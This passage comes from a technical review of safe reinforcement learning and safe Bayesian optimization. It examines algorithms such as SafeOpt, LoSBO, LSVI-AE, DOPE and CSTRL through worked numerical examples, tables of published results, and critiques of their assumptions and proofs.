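A designer who compiles successor sets from logs will miss outcomes that have not happened yet. The ramp leads to the Ledge once in 20 trips on average, but the chance of seeing no slip in 20 trips is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 per cent. Getting this chance below 5 per cent takes 59 trips. If the robot slipped only once in a thousand trips, it would take about 3,000, and the designer would need similar evidence for every other action in every state. Xiong and colleagues let their learner build the sets from the moves it observes. These sets contain no false entries, but they lack a real successor until the learner has landed there.

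A seed can also be correct for one machine and wrong for another. Tokmak and colleagues describe a system whose distance $x$ from its resting point changes at each step according to

$$x_{k+1}=a\,x_k$$

With $a=0.9999$, the distance shrinks to almost nothing over 100,000 steps. With $a=1.0001$, it grows about 22,000-fold. They use the example to show how abruptly performance can change at the edge of the safe region, and the same arithmetic also applies to two machines of the same model. If a little wear raises $a$ from 0.9999 to 1.0001, a controller that passed every test on one machine will fail on the other. The six simulated machines don't show how often this happens, because the trained policies remained safe after the changes.

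### A constant that engineers can't supply

Even a correct seed is not enough, because the learner also needs constants for its confidence bounds. SafeOpt, a widely used algorithm for safe Bayesian optimization, certifies settings much as SafeMDP certifies states, and $\beta_t$ again sets the width of its confidence intervals. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend a modern formula for this width, which for small $\lambda$ can be written as

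$$\beta_t=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\Big(I+\frac{K_t}{\lambda}\Big)+2\ln\frac1\delta}$$

Here $R$ describes the size of the noise, $\lambda$ is the noise variance that the Gaussian process assumes, $K_t$ holds the kernel values between measured settings, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. The difficulty is $B$, which must be at least the RKHS norm of the unknown function. This norm measures how large and how rapid the function's fluctuations are, relative to the chosen kernel.

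Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a value for $B$. Measurements don't provide a value either, because they give only a lower bound on the norm; the function may dip sharply between two measured points. The designer also can't try out several values on the machine, since the safety requirement applies from the first trial.

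Programmers have usually avoided the problem by fixing $\beta_t$ at 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues list the SafeMDP experiments as one example. To test fixed values, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, for which the formula never gives a $\beta_t$ below 10. For each function they drew 10,000 noisy data sets and checked whether intervals with $\beta_t=2$ contained the whole function. On average the intervals failed for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, close to the largest possible for that average, which suggests that the intervals failed almost always for some functions and almost never for others.

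### How often SafeOpt broke the limit

Intervals that fail somewhere don't always lead to an unsafe trial, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran the algorithm itself. They used 100 functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version 10,000 times per function. Performance is the value of the setting that the algorithm estimates to be best at the end, scaled so that 0 per cent is the safety threshold and 100 per cent is the function's maximum. The last row shows LoSBO, their own remedy.

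| Version | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation, on average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta_t=2$ | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, $B=2.5$ (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, $B=10$ (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, $B=20$ (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

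With $\delta=0.01$, the theory allows violations in at most 1 per cent of runs on each function. The version with $B=2.5$ had an average violation rate of 0.859 per cent across functions, but on the worst one it broke the limit in 1,338 of 10,000 runs. A designer has only one machine and can't know whether it resembles the average function or the worst.

Guessing high is safe, but it stops more runs from starting. Almost a third of the runs never started even with the correct norm, and about two thirds never started with twice that value. The designer would also need some idea of what counts as high, and nobody can estimate the norm.

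### LoSBO replaces one constant with two others

LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization) does without $B$ in its safety check. It relies on a Lipschitz bound $L$ and an upper limit $E$ on the size of the noise. After a reading $y$ at setting $x$, it certifies every setting $x'$ with

$$y-E-L\,d(x,x')\ge h$$

where $h$ is the safety threshold. This is SafeMDP's Lipschitz test with $y-E$ as the lower bound at $x$. If the reading is 5, the noise is at most 0.5, $L$ is 2 and $h$ is 1, LoSBO certifies everything within a distance of 1.75. This guarantee holds with certainty if $L$, $E$ and the seed are right. The Gaussian process only suggests where to look next, so the designer can set $\beta_t$ freely without affecting safety.

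However, SafeOpt's exploration guarantee does not apply to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some unusual cases, although they saw no such cases in their experiments.

LoSBO had no violations in the experiment, which follows from its proof because the experiment used a suitable $L$. Fiedler and colleagues calculated $L$ by evaluating the true function on a fine grid and adding 10 per cent, which nobody can do for an unknown function. If the true value of $L$ in the example above were 3 instead of 2, the function could be as low as $4.5-5.25=-0.75$ at a distance of 1.75. That is well below the threshold, but LoSBO would still certify the setting.

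Fiedler and colleagues' method has the advantage of using a constant that an engineer can reason about, the Lipschitz constant $L$. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* suggests deriving $L$ from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and leaves practitioners to judge in each case whether they trust the result. This is plausible for a well-understood plant. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that engineers have applied the method to a car's steering controller, but warns that finding an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is "not trivial".

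### Estimating the constant from data

Tokmak and colleagues object that the Lipschitz constant is as hard to estimate as the norm. They keep the norm but estimate it during learning. In each round, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings so far and sets $B$ to roughly the eightieth largest of their norms. A neural network can raise this value but never lower it. As readings accumulate, the random functions become more alike and the estimate tightens.

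In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low only twice. In the simulated machines, SafeOpt with a low guess for $B$ often broke the limit, for example by crashing the lunar lander, while a high guess mostly made it explore too little or stop early. The new algorithm stayed safe and improved the reward in all six simulations, but its formal guarantee is weaker than these results. With the settings in the paper, the probability of a run without violations is at least $0.9\times0.99$, or about 89 per cent, and this bound holds only with 99 per cent confidence.

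The promise also depends on a new assumption, which Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge, that the norm of the unknown function behaves like a draw from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Instead of guessing $B$, the designer has to choose a way of generating functions that resemble the real one. The test was favourable because the test functions were random sums of kernels, much like the functions that the algorithm generates.

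*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* goes further and uses neither constant. It samples functions from a chosen distribution and takes their highest and lowest values at each setting as the bounds. The designer can include functions with sudden jumps, which a Lipschitz bound would rule out. The method tuned a real pendulum without a violation, but the paper states that the guarantee depends on the chosen distribution.

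*Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) still requires the user to supply an upper bound on the norm, and it also needs a set of safe starting parameters. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) write in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that no general solution exists so far. Their method fits smooth curves through more and more closely spaced readings, tracks how the norm of these curves rises, and extrapolates to the limit. It requires noise-free readings and safe access to the function. The method suits a designer who wants to approximate an existing controller that is slow to compute, but not a learner that doesn't yet know where it can safely measure.

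### Missing knowledge and wrong knowledge

A designer who is aware that this safety knowledge is missing can plan for it, for example by considering a learner with a proven limit on total violation, such as that of Wei and colleagues. The designer can then compare that limit with the damage a violation would do, and may decide not to run the learner at all.

Wrong knowledge produces no such warning. The algorithm runs as before, but the theorem no longer applies. SafeOpt and LoSBO, for example, never remove settings from their safe set, so if the seed contains an unsafe setting, they go on permitting it however bad the readings are. The violation counts above don't include violations caused by this error, because Fiedler and colleagues gave every run a safe seed.

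Test runs may not reveal the problem either. With $B=2.5$, about 87 per cent of the runs on the worst function had no violation, so a designer who made five independent test runs on it would see no violation about half the time.

Readings can sometimes show that a constant is too low. $L$ is too low if two noise-free readings differ by more than $L$ times the distance between the points where they were taken, and $B$ is too low if the smoothest curve through such readings has a norm above $B$. But no finite number of readings can show that either constant is high enough, since the function may change sharply where nobody has measured. Tokmak and colleagues expect the function to be least smooth in the unsafe areas, where a safe learner takes no readings.

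## LSVI-AE, which learns with no known safe action

*Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025), a paper on optimization under slowly changing constraints, calls a known safe starting point a standard assumption in safe optimization. Wei and colleagues drop this assumption and accept that the learner will break the limit for a while. Their algorithm, LSVI-AE (Least-Squares Value Iteration with Aggressive Exploration), has a bound on cumulative violation but no guarantee that every step is safe.

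LSVI-AE still requires every state to have a safe action at every step, but the learner doesn't need to be told which one it is, and the safe actions don't have to be connected. On a throttle with only two settings, 0 and 0.5, SLUCB-QVI can never leave 0 because it can't certify 0.5 as safe using only data from 0. LSVI-AE tries 0.5 without certifying it first.

### A penalty that never falls

Let $g_h(s,a)=c_h(s,a)-\tau$ be the amount by which an action's cost exceeds the limit, so that a positive value means the action is unsafe. In state $s$ at step $h$ of episode $k$, LSVI-AE takes the action

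$$a_h^k=\arg\max_a\Big\{Q_h^k(s,a)-Z_h^k\,\big[\hat g_h^k(s,a)\big]_+\Big\}$$

Here $Q_h^k$ is an optimistic estimate of the reward from this step onwards, computed much as in LSVI-UCB. The estimate $\hat g_h^k$ is also optimistic, because it is a lower confidence bound on the excess cost. The learner penalizes an action only once it can infer from the data, with high probability, that the action is unsafe. The penalty is the action's estimated excess cost multiplied by the penalty factor $Z_h^k$.

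The factor starts at 1, and the learner updates it after every episode:

$$Z_h^{k+1}=\max\Big\{Z_h^k+\big[g_h(s_h^k,a_h^k)\big]_+,\;k\Big\}$$

Each violation raises the penalty factor, and a safe step never lowers it. Even without violations, the factor grows with the number of episodes. A fixed penalty would have to be large enough from the start to outweigh the extra reward of any unsafe action, and the designer doesn't know how large that is.

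### An example with one state and two actions

Suppose there is one state and one step per episode, and the learner knows the rewards. Action A has a reward of 1 and a cost 0.2 above the limit. Action B has a reward of 0.3 and is safe. After $n$ trials of an action, the confidence interval for its cost extends $1/\sqrt n$ on either side of the average observed cost. For simplicity, assume this average equals the true cost.

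For the first 25 trials of A, the lower bound $0.2-1/\sqrt n$ is zero or less, so A pays no penalty and the learner takes it every time. Then the penalty begins to grow:

| Episode | Earlier trials of A | Lower bound on A's excess | Penalty factor | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 32 | 31 | 0.0204 | 31 | 0.37 | 0.3 |
| 33 | 32 | 0.0232 | 32 | 0.26 | 0.3 |

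The learner therefore takes A in 32 episodes, for a total violation of $32\times0.2=6.4$, and switches to B in episode 33. The regret after 32 episodes is $-22.4$, because A earns 0.7 more per episode than the best safe action. The penalty factor keeps rising while the estimate for A stays the same, so the learner never returns to A. In the actual algorithm, the confidence intervals also widen slowly with the logarithm of the number of episodes, so the learner would return to A occasionally.

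With a fixed penalty factor of 1, A's score could never fall below 0.8, and the learner would take A forever. A fixed factor of 4 would be enough here, but if A exceeded the limit by only 0.01, the factor would have to be above 70.

Actions that are only slightly unsafe lead to the largest total violation, because the learner needs so many readings to recognize them:

| A's excess over the limit | Trials before the learner drops A | Total violation |
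|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 32 | 6.4 |
| 0.02 | 2,570 | 51.4 |
| 0.01 | 10,140 | 101.4 |

Over 10,000 episodes, an excess of 0.01 is close to the worst case, with a total violation of 100. A much smaller excess would add up to less even if the learner took A every time. The worst total is therefore about $\sqrt{K}$, which is where the square root in the violation bound comes from.

### How the usual update lets violations cancel

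Standard primal-dual methods use an update that looks almost the same:

$$Z_h^{k+1}=\max\big\{Z_h^k+g_h(s_h^k,a_h^k),\;0\big\}$$

The difference is that $g_h$ has no plus sign, so a step below the limit lowers the factor. The usual action rule, which maximizes $Q-Z\hat g$, has no plus sign either, so it rewards an action for being further below the limit than necessary.

Suppose B's cost is 0.2 below the limit and the learner already knows both costs exactly. A's score is then $1-0.2Z$ and B's is $0.3+0.2Z$, so the learner prefers A whenever $Z$ is below 1.75. $Z$ starts at 1 and reaches 1.8 after four episodes of A. The learner then takes B, which lowers $Z$ to 1.6, so it returns to A and alternates between the two from then on. After 10,000 episodes it has taken A 5,002 times, for a total violation of about 1,000, even though it knew both costs from the start. If B's safe episodes offset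 A's violations, the total is only 0.8.

This behaviour is correct for a limit on average cost, where taking A half the time is the best policy, but useless for a step-wise constraint. The plus sign in the update alone stops the alternation, because the factor can no longer fall. Without the plus sign in the action rule, an ever-larger factor would push the learner towards the action with the lowest cost, even if another safe action earned far more reward.

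Müller and colleagues also repair primal-dual methods, adding one term that keeps the policy somewhat random and another that shrinks the penalty a little at every update. These terms damp the oscillations, so the policy itself converges, not just its average over time. They present this as the first primal-dual algorithm with a sublinear bound on violation when errors can't cancel. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) later improved the bounds on regret and violation to order $\sqrt K$, and *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives a bound without cancellation for a model with very many states. But these papers limit the expected total cost of an episode, and the analyses by Müller and colleagues and in the 2026 paper also need a policy that stays strictly below the limit. As explained earlier, no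 such policy exists when a strict step-wise constraint is rewritten as a limit on total cost.

### The bounds and why they hold

With high probability, and leaving out logarithmic factors, Wei and colleagues state these bounds for a linear MDP with $d$ features:

| Quantity | Order of the bound |
|---|---|
| Regret | $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$ |
| Violation, costs linear in the features | $H\sqrt{dK}$ |
| Violation, costs described by a kernel | $H\gamma_K\sqrt K$ |

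As in SafeMDP, $\gamma_K$ is the most information that $K$ readings can give. It grows only logarithmically for very smooth kernels. For rough ones it can grow faster than $\sqrt K$, and the violation bound then allows a violation in every episode. In both cases, the rewards and transitions must be linear in the features.

The proof starts from the best safe action $a^*$. Its true excess is at most zero, so its optimistic estimate is too, and it never pays a penalty. The learner chose $a_h^k$ because its score was at least as high:

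$$Q_h^k(s,a_h^k)-Z_h^k\big[\hat g_h^k(s,a_h^k)\big]_+\ge Q_h^k(s,a^*)$$

The learner's estimated value is at least its estimate for $a^*$, which is at least the true value of the best safe policy. Regret is therefore at most the amount by which the learner overestimates the value of its own policy, and the standard argument for LSVI-UCB bounds this amount. LSVI-AE never excludes the best action, so the standard exploration bonus is enough and the regret bound doesn't depend on a safety margin. SLUCB-QVI needs a larger bonus because its certified set may not yet contain the best action.

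Second, we can rearrange the inequality to limit the estimated excess of the chosen action:

$$\big[\hat g_h^k(s,a_h^k)\big]_+\le\frac{Q_h^k(s,a_h^k)-Q_h^k(s,a^*)}{Z_h^k}\le\frac{H}{Z_h^k}$$

Because $Z_h^k$ is roughly $k$ or more, these terms sum to roughly $H^2\log K$ over all steps and episodes. The true excess is larger than the estimate by at most the width of the confidence interval. The widths shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, and their sum, which grows like $\sqrt K$, is the main part of the violation bound.

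The proof uses only the floor of $k$ on the penalty factor, not the part that records past violations, so an infinite factor would also work. The learner would then drop an action as soon as its lower bound rose above the limit. In the example, this happens after 26 trials and a violation of 5.2 instead of 6.4. With a finite penalty, however, the learner can still choose the least bad action if the confidence intervals are wrong and every action looks unsafe.

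The stated bound for linear costs appears to be too low by a factor of $\sqrt d$. In the appendix, the width of the confidence intervals contributes a factor of $\sqrt d$ and the sum over episodes contributes $\sqrt{dK}$, which gives $Hd\sqrt K$. The kernel bound gives the same result for a linear kernel, since $\gamma_K$ is then of order $d\log K$. The missing factor does not change the growth with $K$, but it equals 20 when there are 400 features.

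### What the designer still has to know

LSVI-AE needs less than SLUCB-QVI and LSVI-NEW, and Wei and colleagues list no special assumptions for it in their table comparing the three algorithms. However, the designer must still supply suitable features or a kernel, and the kernel version assumes that the RKHS norm of the cost function is at most 1. The paper calls this "without loss of generality", but rescaling the function to meet this condition requires an upper limit on its norm. This limit is the constant $B$, which Fiedler and colleagues found no way to derive from ordinary engineering knowledge.

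The assumption that every state has a safe action also rules out dead ends such as the warehouse Ledge. LSVI-AE penalizes an action only for its cost at the current step. When it works backwards through the episode, it passes on the chosen action's estimated reward without subtracting the penalty. The ramp's cost of 0.2 is well under the limit, so taking it at the Dock incurs no penalty, and the penalties at the Ledge don't affect that choice. The robot would therefore keep using the ramp, as it did under LSVI-NEW when the Ledge was missing from the successor sets, and its total violation would grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

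### An open question about the value estimates

The regret proof for SLUCB-QVI contained an error because the covering number of its value functions could be much larger than assumed. LSVI-AE doesn't have a certified set, but its value estimates can jump in a similar way. For the next state, the learner uses

$$V_h^k(s)=Q_h^k(s,a_s),\qquad a_s=\arg\max_a\Big\{Q_h^k(s,a)-Z_h^k\big[\hat g_h^k(s,a)\big]_+\Big\}$$

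In the example above, with a penalty factor of 32 and the same Q-function throughout, the learner chooses A if the lower bound on A's excess is 0.0218, and the value is 1. If the bound is 0.0219, it chooses B, and the value is 0.3.

In the appendix, Wei and colleagues build their cover from three lists, one for the weights of the Q-function, one for the matrix in its bonus, and one for feature vectors. They include no list for the penalty factor or the parameters of the cost estimate. With a single state this might not matter, because the features of the chosen action determine the value. With many states, the chosen action can switch at a different point in each state, and the proof doesn't show how one list of feature vectors accounts for all the combinations.

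This may be a gap in the proof or only a missing explanation. Roknilamouki and colleagues, who found the error in the earlier proof, cite LSVI-AE as related work without raising this objection, and there seems to be no published correction or defence. The question matters mainly when there are very many states. If there are finitely many states and each state-action pair has its own feature, one can cover all value functions by listing values state by state, and the list is short enough for the regret bound.

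The violation bound doesn't depend on the answer. It requires that the confidence intervals for cost be correct and that the estimated values lie between 0 and $H$, which the learner can ensure by clipping them. There may also be a simple fix for the regret bound. The lemma in the appendix defines the value as the highest score after subtracting the penalty, but the algorithm uses a different value. In the example, the lemma's value changes only from 0.302 to 0.3, so using it in the algorithm would remove the jump, though someone would have to recheck the rest of the proof.

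### Can any learner do better?

Wei and colleagues also state that, for any algorithm, there is a problem on which expected regret is at least of order $Hd\sqrt{HK}$ and expected violation is at least of order $\sqrt{HK}$. If so, no algorithm could improve on how LSVI-AE's bounds grow with $K$, and those bounds would differ from these lower bounds only by factors of $d$ and $H$.

The proof uses a chain of states in which each action is a list of $d-1$ plus or minus signs. In each state, exactly one list is safe, and that list also gives the best chance of moving to a state with reward. The chances for different lists are so close that a learner that watches only the transitions can hardly tell the lists apart.

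But the learner also sees costs, and these show which list is right, because every wrong list has an excess of 1 and the right one has an excess of 0. With $d=4$ and $H=3$ there are eight lists and three states. If the cost readings have no noise, a learner that never repeats an unsafe choice makes at most $3\times7=21$ violations, however long it runs. The formula in the proof exceeds 21 from about 250,000 episodes onwards, so it can't hold for this learner. The costs are also not linear in the features, so the problem is outside the class for which the paper states its linear violation bound.

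The lower bound on regret still holds, because one can remove the costs from the problem and use the known result for learning without constraints. It is also plausible that violation must grow on the order of $\sqrt K$. Suppose action A exceeds the limit by 0.005 in one world and stays 0.005 below it in another, and each cost reading has noise with a standard deviation of 1. After 10,000 readings, the standard error is 0.01, as large as the difference between the two worlds. A learner with low regret has to take A most of the time in the world where it is safe, so it will also take A often in the other. If it took A in all 10,000 episodes there, the total violation would be 50, or half of $\sqrt{10{,}000}$. Always taking B would avoid this violation, but the learner's regret would then be 7,000 in the world where A is safe.

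### The Frozen Lake simulation

Wei and colleagues tested LSVI-AE on the 10-by-10 Frozen Lake grid that Amani and colleagues used, with the same random slips. The agent receives a reward of 6 at the goal and 0.01 elsewhere. Hitting a hazard has a cost of 1, a safe move has a cost of $-1$, and the limit is 0. The simulation ran for 1,000 episodes of 15 steps, with a separate feature for each of the 400 state-action pairs.

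| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| LSVI, which ignores the limit | high reward and high cost |
| LSVI-Primal, with the usual primal-dual update | little learning progress, and a cost lower only than that of LSVI |
| LSVI-AE | reward comparable to that of LSVI, at a much lower cost |

A map of the squares the agents visited also shows that, after 500 episodes, LSVI-AE had largely stopped taking unsafe actions and had found the best route. The paper presents these results only as plots and doesn't state how many runs they cover.

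The costs in this simulation put LSVI-Primal at a disadvantage. Each safe move earns one unit of credit, so at any given step of the episode the agent can hit a hazard in every second episode without its penalty rising in the long run. The comparison therefore confirms that the usual update lets credit from safe moves cancel violations, but it doesn't show how LSVI-AE compares with methods designed for step-wise constraints. Wei and colleagues did not test SLUCB-QVI or LSVI-NEW on the same grid, which would have shown how much a known safe action or a safe graph helps.

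The simulation must have used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem's, but the paper doesn't give their width. For 400 features and 15 steps, the theorem's intervals are so wide that 1,000 trials of a hazardous move would not raise its lower bound above the limit. No action would ever be penalized, and LSVI-AE would behave exactly like LSVI, but the plotted agent clearly did better than that.

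It is also unclear how strict the constraint was. If a move's cost depends on where the agent lands, a move with a 5 per cent chance of hitting a hazard has an average cost of $0.05-0.95=-0.9$ and counts as very safe. An agent could then stay within the limit and still hit hazards regularly, as it could under the limit Amani and colleagues set on the same grid.

### When early risk-taking pays

The two-action example gives some support to Wei and colleagues' case for taking risks early, because the learner finds the safe action after 32 unsafe episodes and stays with it. During those episodes, however, it does exactly what a learner with no safety limit would do. If the robot is used for only 20 episodes, LSVI-AE gives no protection.

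Whether the early risk is worthwhile also depends on the designer's alternatives. If somebody knows that B is safe, a cautious learner can start with B and never break the limit. Trying A increases reward only if A turns out to be safe. Suppose the chance of this is 10 per cent and there are 10,000 episodes. Trying A then gains an average of $0.1\times0.7\times10{,}000=700$ in reward and causes an average violation of $0.9\times6.4=5.76$. That is worthwhile if the designer would accept one unit of violation for about 120 units of reward.

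Both this comparison and the bound on total violation treat harm as additive. Five episodes of A count as much as one step with an excess of 1, the most the model allows, so a crash can never count for more than a few mild violations. The learner also has to survive its mistakes, since it needs 32 readings to drop A and three to drop an action with an excess of 0.9. Each episode has to start afresh, whatever happened in the one before. Aggressive exploration therefore makes sense only if violations are small and repeatable and are followed by a reset, which excludes irreversible harm.

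*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) similarly recommends hard constraints where one violation would be catastrophic, such as collisions in autonomous driving or voltage limits in power systems. It recommends soft constraints for exploration in simulation, limits that express preferences, and violations the system can recover from, such as a slightly excessive speed. Wei and colleagues motivate their work with autonomous vehicles that must avoid dangerous manoeuvres at all times, and treatment recommendations that must not breach patients' privacy. Both applications are poor candidates for LSVI-AE by this standard, because a car can't be allowed to collide 32 times to learn which manoeuvre is dangerous, and a leaked medical record can't be made confidential again.

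A simulator meets all the conditions for early risk-taking. A designer could run LSVI-AE there until it settles on safe actions, then give those actions to a cautious learner on the real machine as its initial safe set. They would be safe there only if the simulator modeled costs accurately near the limit, where LSVI-AE needs the most readings to tell safe actions from unsafe ones.

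## Finding a safe policy first when only average cost is limited

When the limit applies to the expected total cost of an episode, a learner that starts without a safe policy can do better than LSVI-AE by confining all its violations to a first phase. The length of that phase doesn't depend on how many episodes follow.

*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) simulates a problem that suits a limit on average cost. A base station streams media to a device in episodes of ten time slots, and in each slot it chooses a fast or a slow service. The fast service delivers a packet with probability 0.9 and the slow one with probability 0.1. Playback fails when the device's buffer is empty. Each fast slot has a cost of 1, and the average total cost per episode must not exceed 5. An episode with seven fast slots is allowed if other episodes have few enough to keep the average within the limit.

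The station doesn't know in advance how the buffer will fill and empty, so it can't calculate how many fast slots a rule such as "use the fast service when the buffer is nearly empty" would take.

### Slater's condition and the use of a margin

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ and $\xi$ the limit. Slater's condition requires that some policy $\pi^\circ$ stay below the limit by a margin $m$:

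$$J(\pi^\circ)\le\xi-m,\qquad m>0$$

If there are several limits, the same policy must keep every average cost strictly below its limit. In the streaming problem, a policy that uses the fast service once per episode on average has a margin of 4.

Slater's condition only states that such a policy exists. A learner that also knows the policy and its cost can try a new policy without breaking the limit. At the start of each episode it tosses a biased coin, which selects the known policy with probability $\psi$ and the new one otherwise. If $U$ is an upper confidence bound on the cost of the new policy, and $U$ is above the limit, the smallest safe probability is

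$$\psi=\frac{U-\xi}{U-J(\pi^\circ)}$$

With a limit of 5 and a known policy that costs 1, this gives:

| Upper bound on the new policy's cost | Probability of playing the known policy |
|---|---|
| 10 (no data yet) | 56% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 5 or less | 0% |

As data accumulate and the bound falls, the learner shifts weight to the new policy. The known policy has to be *strictly* safe because, if its cost were exactly 5, the formula would give $\psi=1$ and the learner could never try anything else.

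As in RSLUCB-QVI, mixing removes the need for star-convexity, because the expected cost of a mixture is the weighted average of the two costs.

### Three algorithms that know a safe policy

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, use mixtures only in the proof. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, uses its estimates of costs and transitions to calculate an upper bound on the cost of every policy. At first these estimates are so poor that even the known policy appears unsafe. The learner plays that policy until its upper bound falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit, which is 3 in the streaming example. From then on, the learner picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose upper bound is within the limit.

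The midpoint rule guarantees that the learner has new policies to choose from. Suppose the bound is 3 for the known policy and 9 for the best one. A mixture that plays the best policy a third of the time then has a bound of $\tfrac23\times3+\tfrac13\times9=5$, which is just allowed. Like SLUCB-QVI, OptPess-LP needs a larger exploration bonus when the margin is small, because the best policy may not be allowed yet. With high probability no policy it plays breaks the limit, and its regret is of order

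$$\frac{H^3}{m}\sqrt{|\mathcal S|^3|\mathcal A|K}$$

When Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP, they found that it kept choosing the known policy for long stretches. Their own algorithm, DOPE, adds a second kind of optimism to the bonus for uncertain rewards by planning with the most favourable transition probabilities that the data allow. A policy might stay within the cost limit under these transitions but exceed it under the real ones, so DOPE also adds a penalty to the estimated costs, large enough to cover the difference.

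In simulations averaged over 20 runs, neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP exceeded the cost limit, but only DOPE's regret soon settled into the square-root growth that the theory predicts. OptCMDP, which does not use pessimistic cost estimates, exceeded the limit substantially. Both safe algorithms started from a policy that used a fifth of the permitted cost, and DOPE's regret changed only moderately with other starting policies. The test problems were small. The streaming problem has 21 states, one for each buffer level from 0 to 20, and another has three.

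Both algorithms solve a linear program whose size depends on the number of states, which is impractical for large problems. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* replaces this step for linear MDPs. Its algorithm uses a randomized policy with a single parameter that balances optimism about reward against pessimism about cost, and it sets that parameter by bisection search. The computing time doesn't depend on the number of states.

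The algorithm also has a different rule for when to play the known policy. It plays that policy only in episodes where the margin of error for the policy's cost exceeds half the safety margin. Each such episode yields data about this cost, so the rule soon stops applying. In the simpler bandit problem that the paper analyses first, the bound on the number of these episodes grows only with powers of the logarithm of $K$, and going from 10,000 to a million episodes less than doubles it.

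The regret bounds of all three algorithms contain the factor $1/m$ in front of $\sqrt K$. According to the same paper, nobody knows whether a safe algorithm can avoid this factor.

### CSTRL tosses the coin in practice

Li and colleagues extend this work to several objectives at once, such as speed and low energy use. The user states how much each objective matters, and the algorithm, CSTRL (Constrained Smooth Tchebycheff Reinforcement Learning), looks for a safe policy that keeps the weighted shortfalls small. An objective's shortfall is how far the policy falls below the best value any safe policy could achieve for that objective. Since these best values are unknown, CSTRL also runs an auxiliary policy for each objective to estimate them.

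CSTRL chooses its candidate policies with *lower* bounds on cost, so a candidate may well be unsafe. It then calculates $\psi$ from an upper bound, tosses the coin, and follows the selected policy for the whole episode. With high probability, every policy it executes has an expected cost within the limit.

This guarantee treats the coin toss as part of the policy, so it limits only the cost averaged over both outcomes of the toss. CSTRL's first candidate policy picks actions at random. If the limit is 5, the maximum cost is 10 and the known policy has a cost of 1, CSTRL has a 44 per cent chance of using the random candidate for the whole first episode. The total cost of that episode could be 10, and the violation would still count as zero. OptPess-LP and DOPE would play only the known policy at this point.

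If the learner knows the safe policy but not its cost, a variant called CSTRL-UC first estimates the cost safely by playing that policy repeatedly.

### CSTRL-US finds the safe policy itself

Liu and colleagues had already studied a learner that doesn't know a safe policy. Their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, tightens the limit at first and relaxes it gradually. It still has to know the cost of some strictly safe policy, which would be unusual without knowing the policy itself. Its total violation is bounded by a constant, but this total lets episodes below the limit offset episodes above it. The constant can also be large. For the warehouse, with a limit of 1 on total cost, waiting is below the limit by a margin of 0.9. With a failure probability of 5 per cent, the formula keeps the tightening above half this margin for about 11 million episodes, and the bound allows for a violation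 in each of them.

CSTRL-US, a variant by Li and colleagues, doesn't require knowing a safe policy or its cost. It assumes only that Slater's condition holds. Its measure of violation doesn't let episodes with costs below the limit offset those above it.

**The first phase.** The learner ignores reward and tries to lower cost. One part of the algorithm picks policies that minimize a weighted sum of the costs, while another shifts the weights towards the limits that the learner is doing worst on. After each episode the learner records its slack, meaning the limit minus the observed total cost. The phase ends at the first episode $t$ for which, for every limit $j$,

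$$\sum_{k=1}^{t}\big(\xi_j-\text{observed cost}_j^k\big)\ \ge\ G\sqrt{t\,\ln(\cdots)}$$

Here $G$ is of order $H^2|\mathcal S|\sqrt{|\mathcal A|}+H\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of limits. The logarithm contains the problem size, the permitted failure probability and $t$.

If the learner always played the policy with the largest margin $m$, the left side would grow by $m$ per episode on average. Learning errors and noise reduce the sum, but only by an amount of order $\sqrt t$. Since $mt$ eventually exceeds any multiple of $\sqrt t$, the phase must end. The threshold is high enough that the accumulated slack is very unlikely to be due to luck.

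In the second phase, the learner builds its safe policy by picking uniformly at random among the policies it played in the first phase. Suppose there were only four, with expected costs of 8, 5, 3 and 2. Their average is 4.5, so the mixture is strictly safe under a limit of 5, even though the policy with cost 8 is far above it. The learner also computes a cautious estimate of the margin. With high probability, this estimate is at least $m/2$ and no more than the mixture's true margin. The learner then runs CSTRL with this policy and estimate.

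If $t_s$ is the length of the first phase, the theorem states that with high probability

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J(\pi^k)-\xi\big]_+\le H\,t_s$$

and that no policy breaks the limit after episode $t_s$. With several limits, the sum counts the largest excess in each episode. The bound stays the same whether the learner continues for a thousand more episodes or a billion.

### How the margin sets the length of the first phase

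Up to constants and logarithms, $t_s$ is at most $G^2/m^2$, so halving the margin makes the first phase up to four times as long. The table uses a problem with ten steps, 20 states, four actions, one limit and 100 million episodes. The figures for CSTRL-UC come from its explicit bound

$$t_s\le1+\frac{8H^2\ln(4nK/\delta)}{m^2}$$

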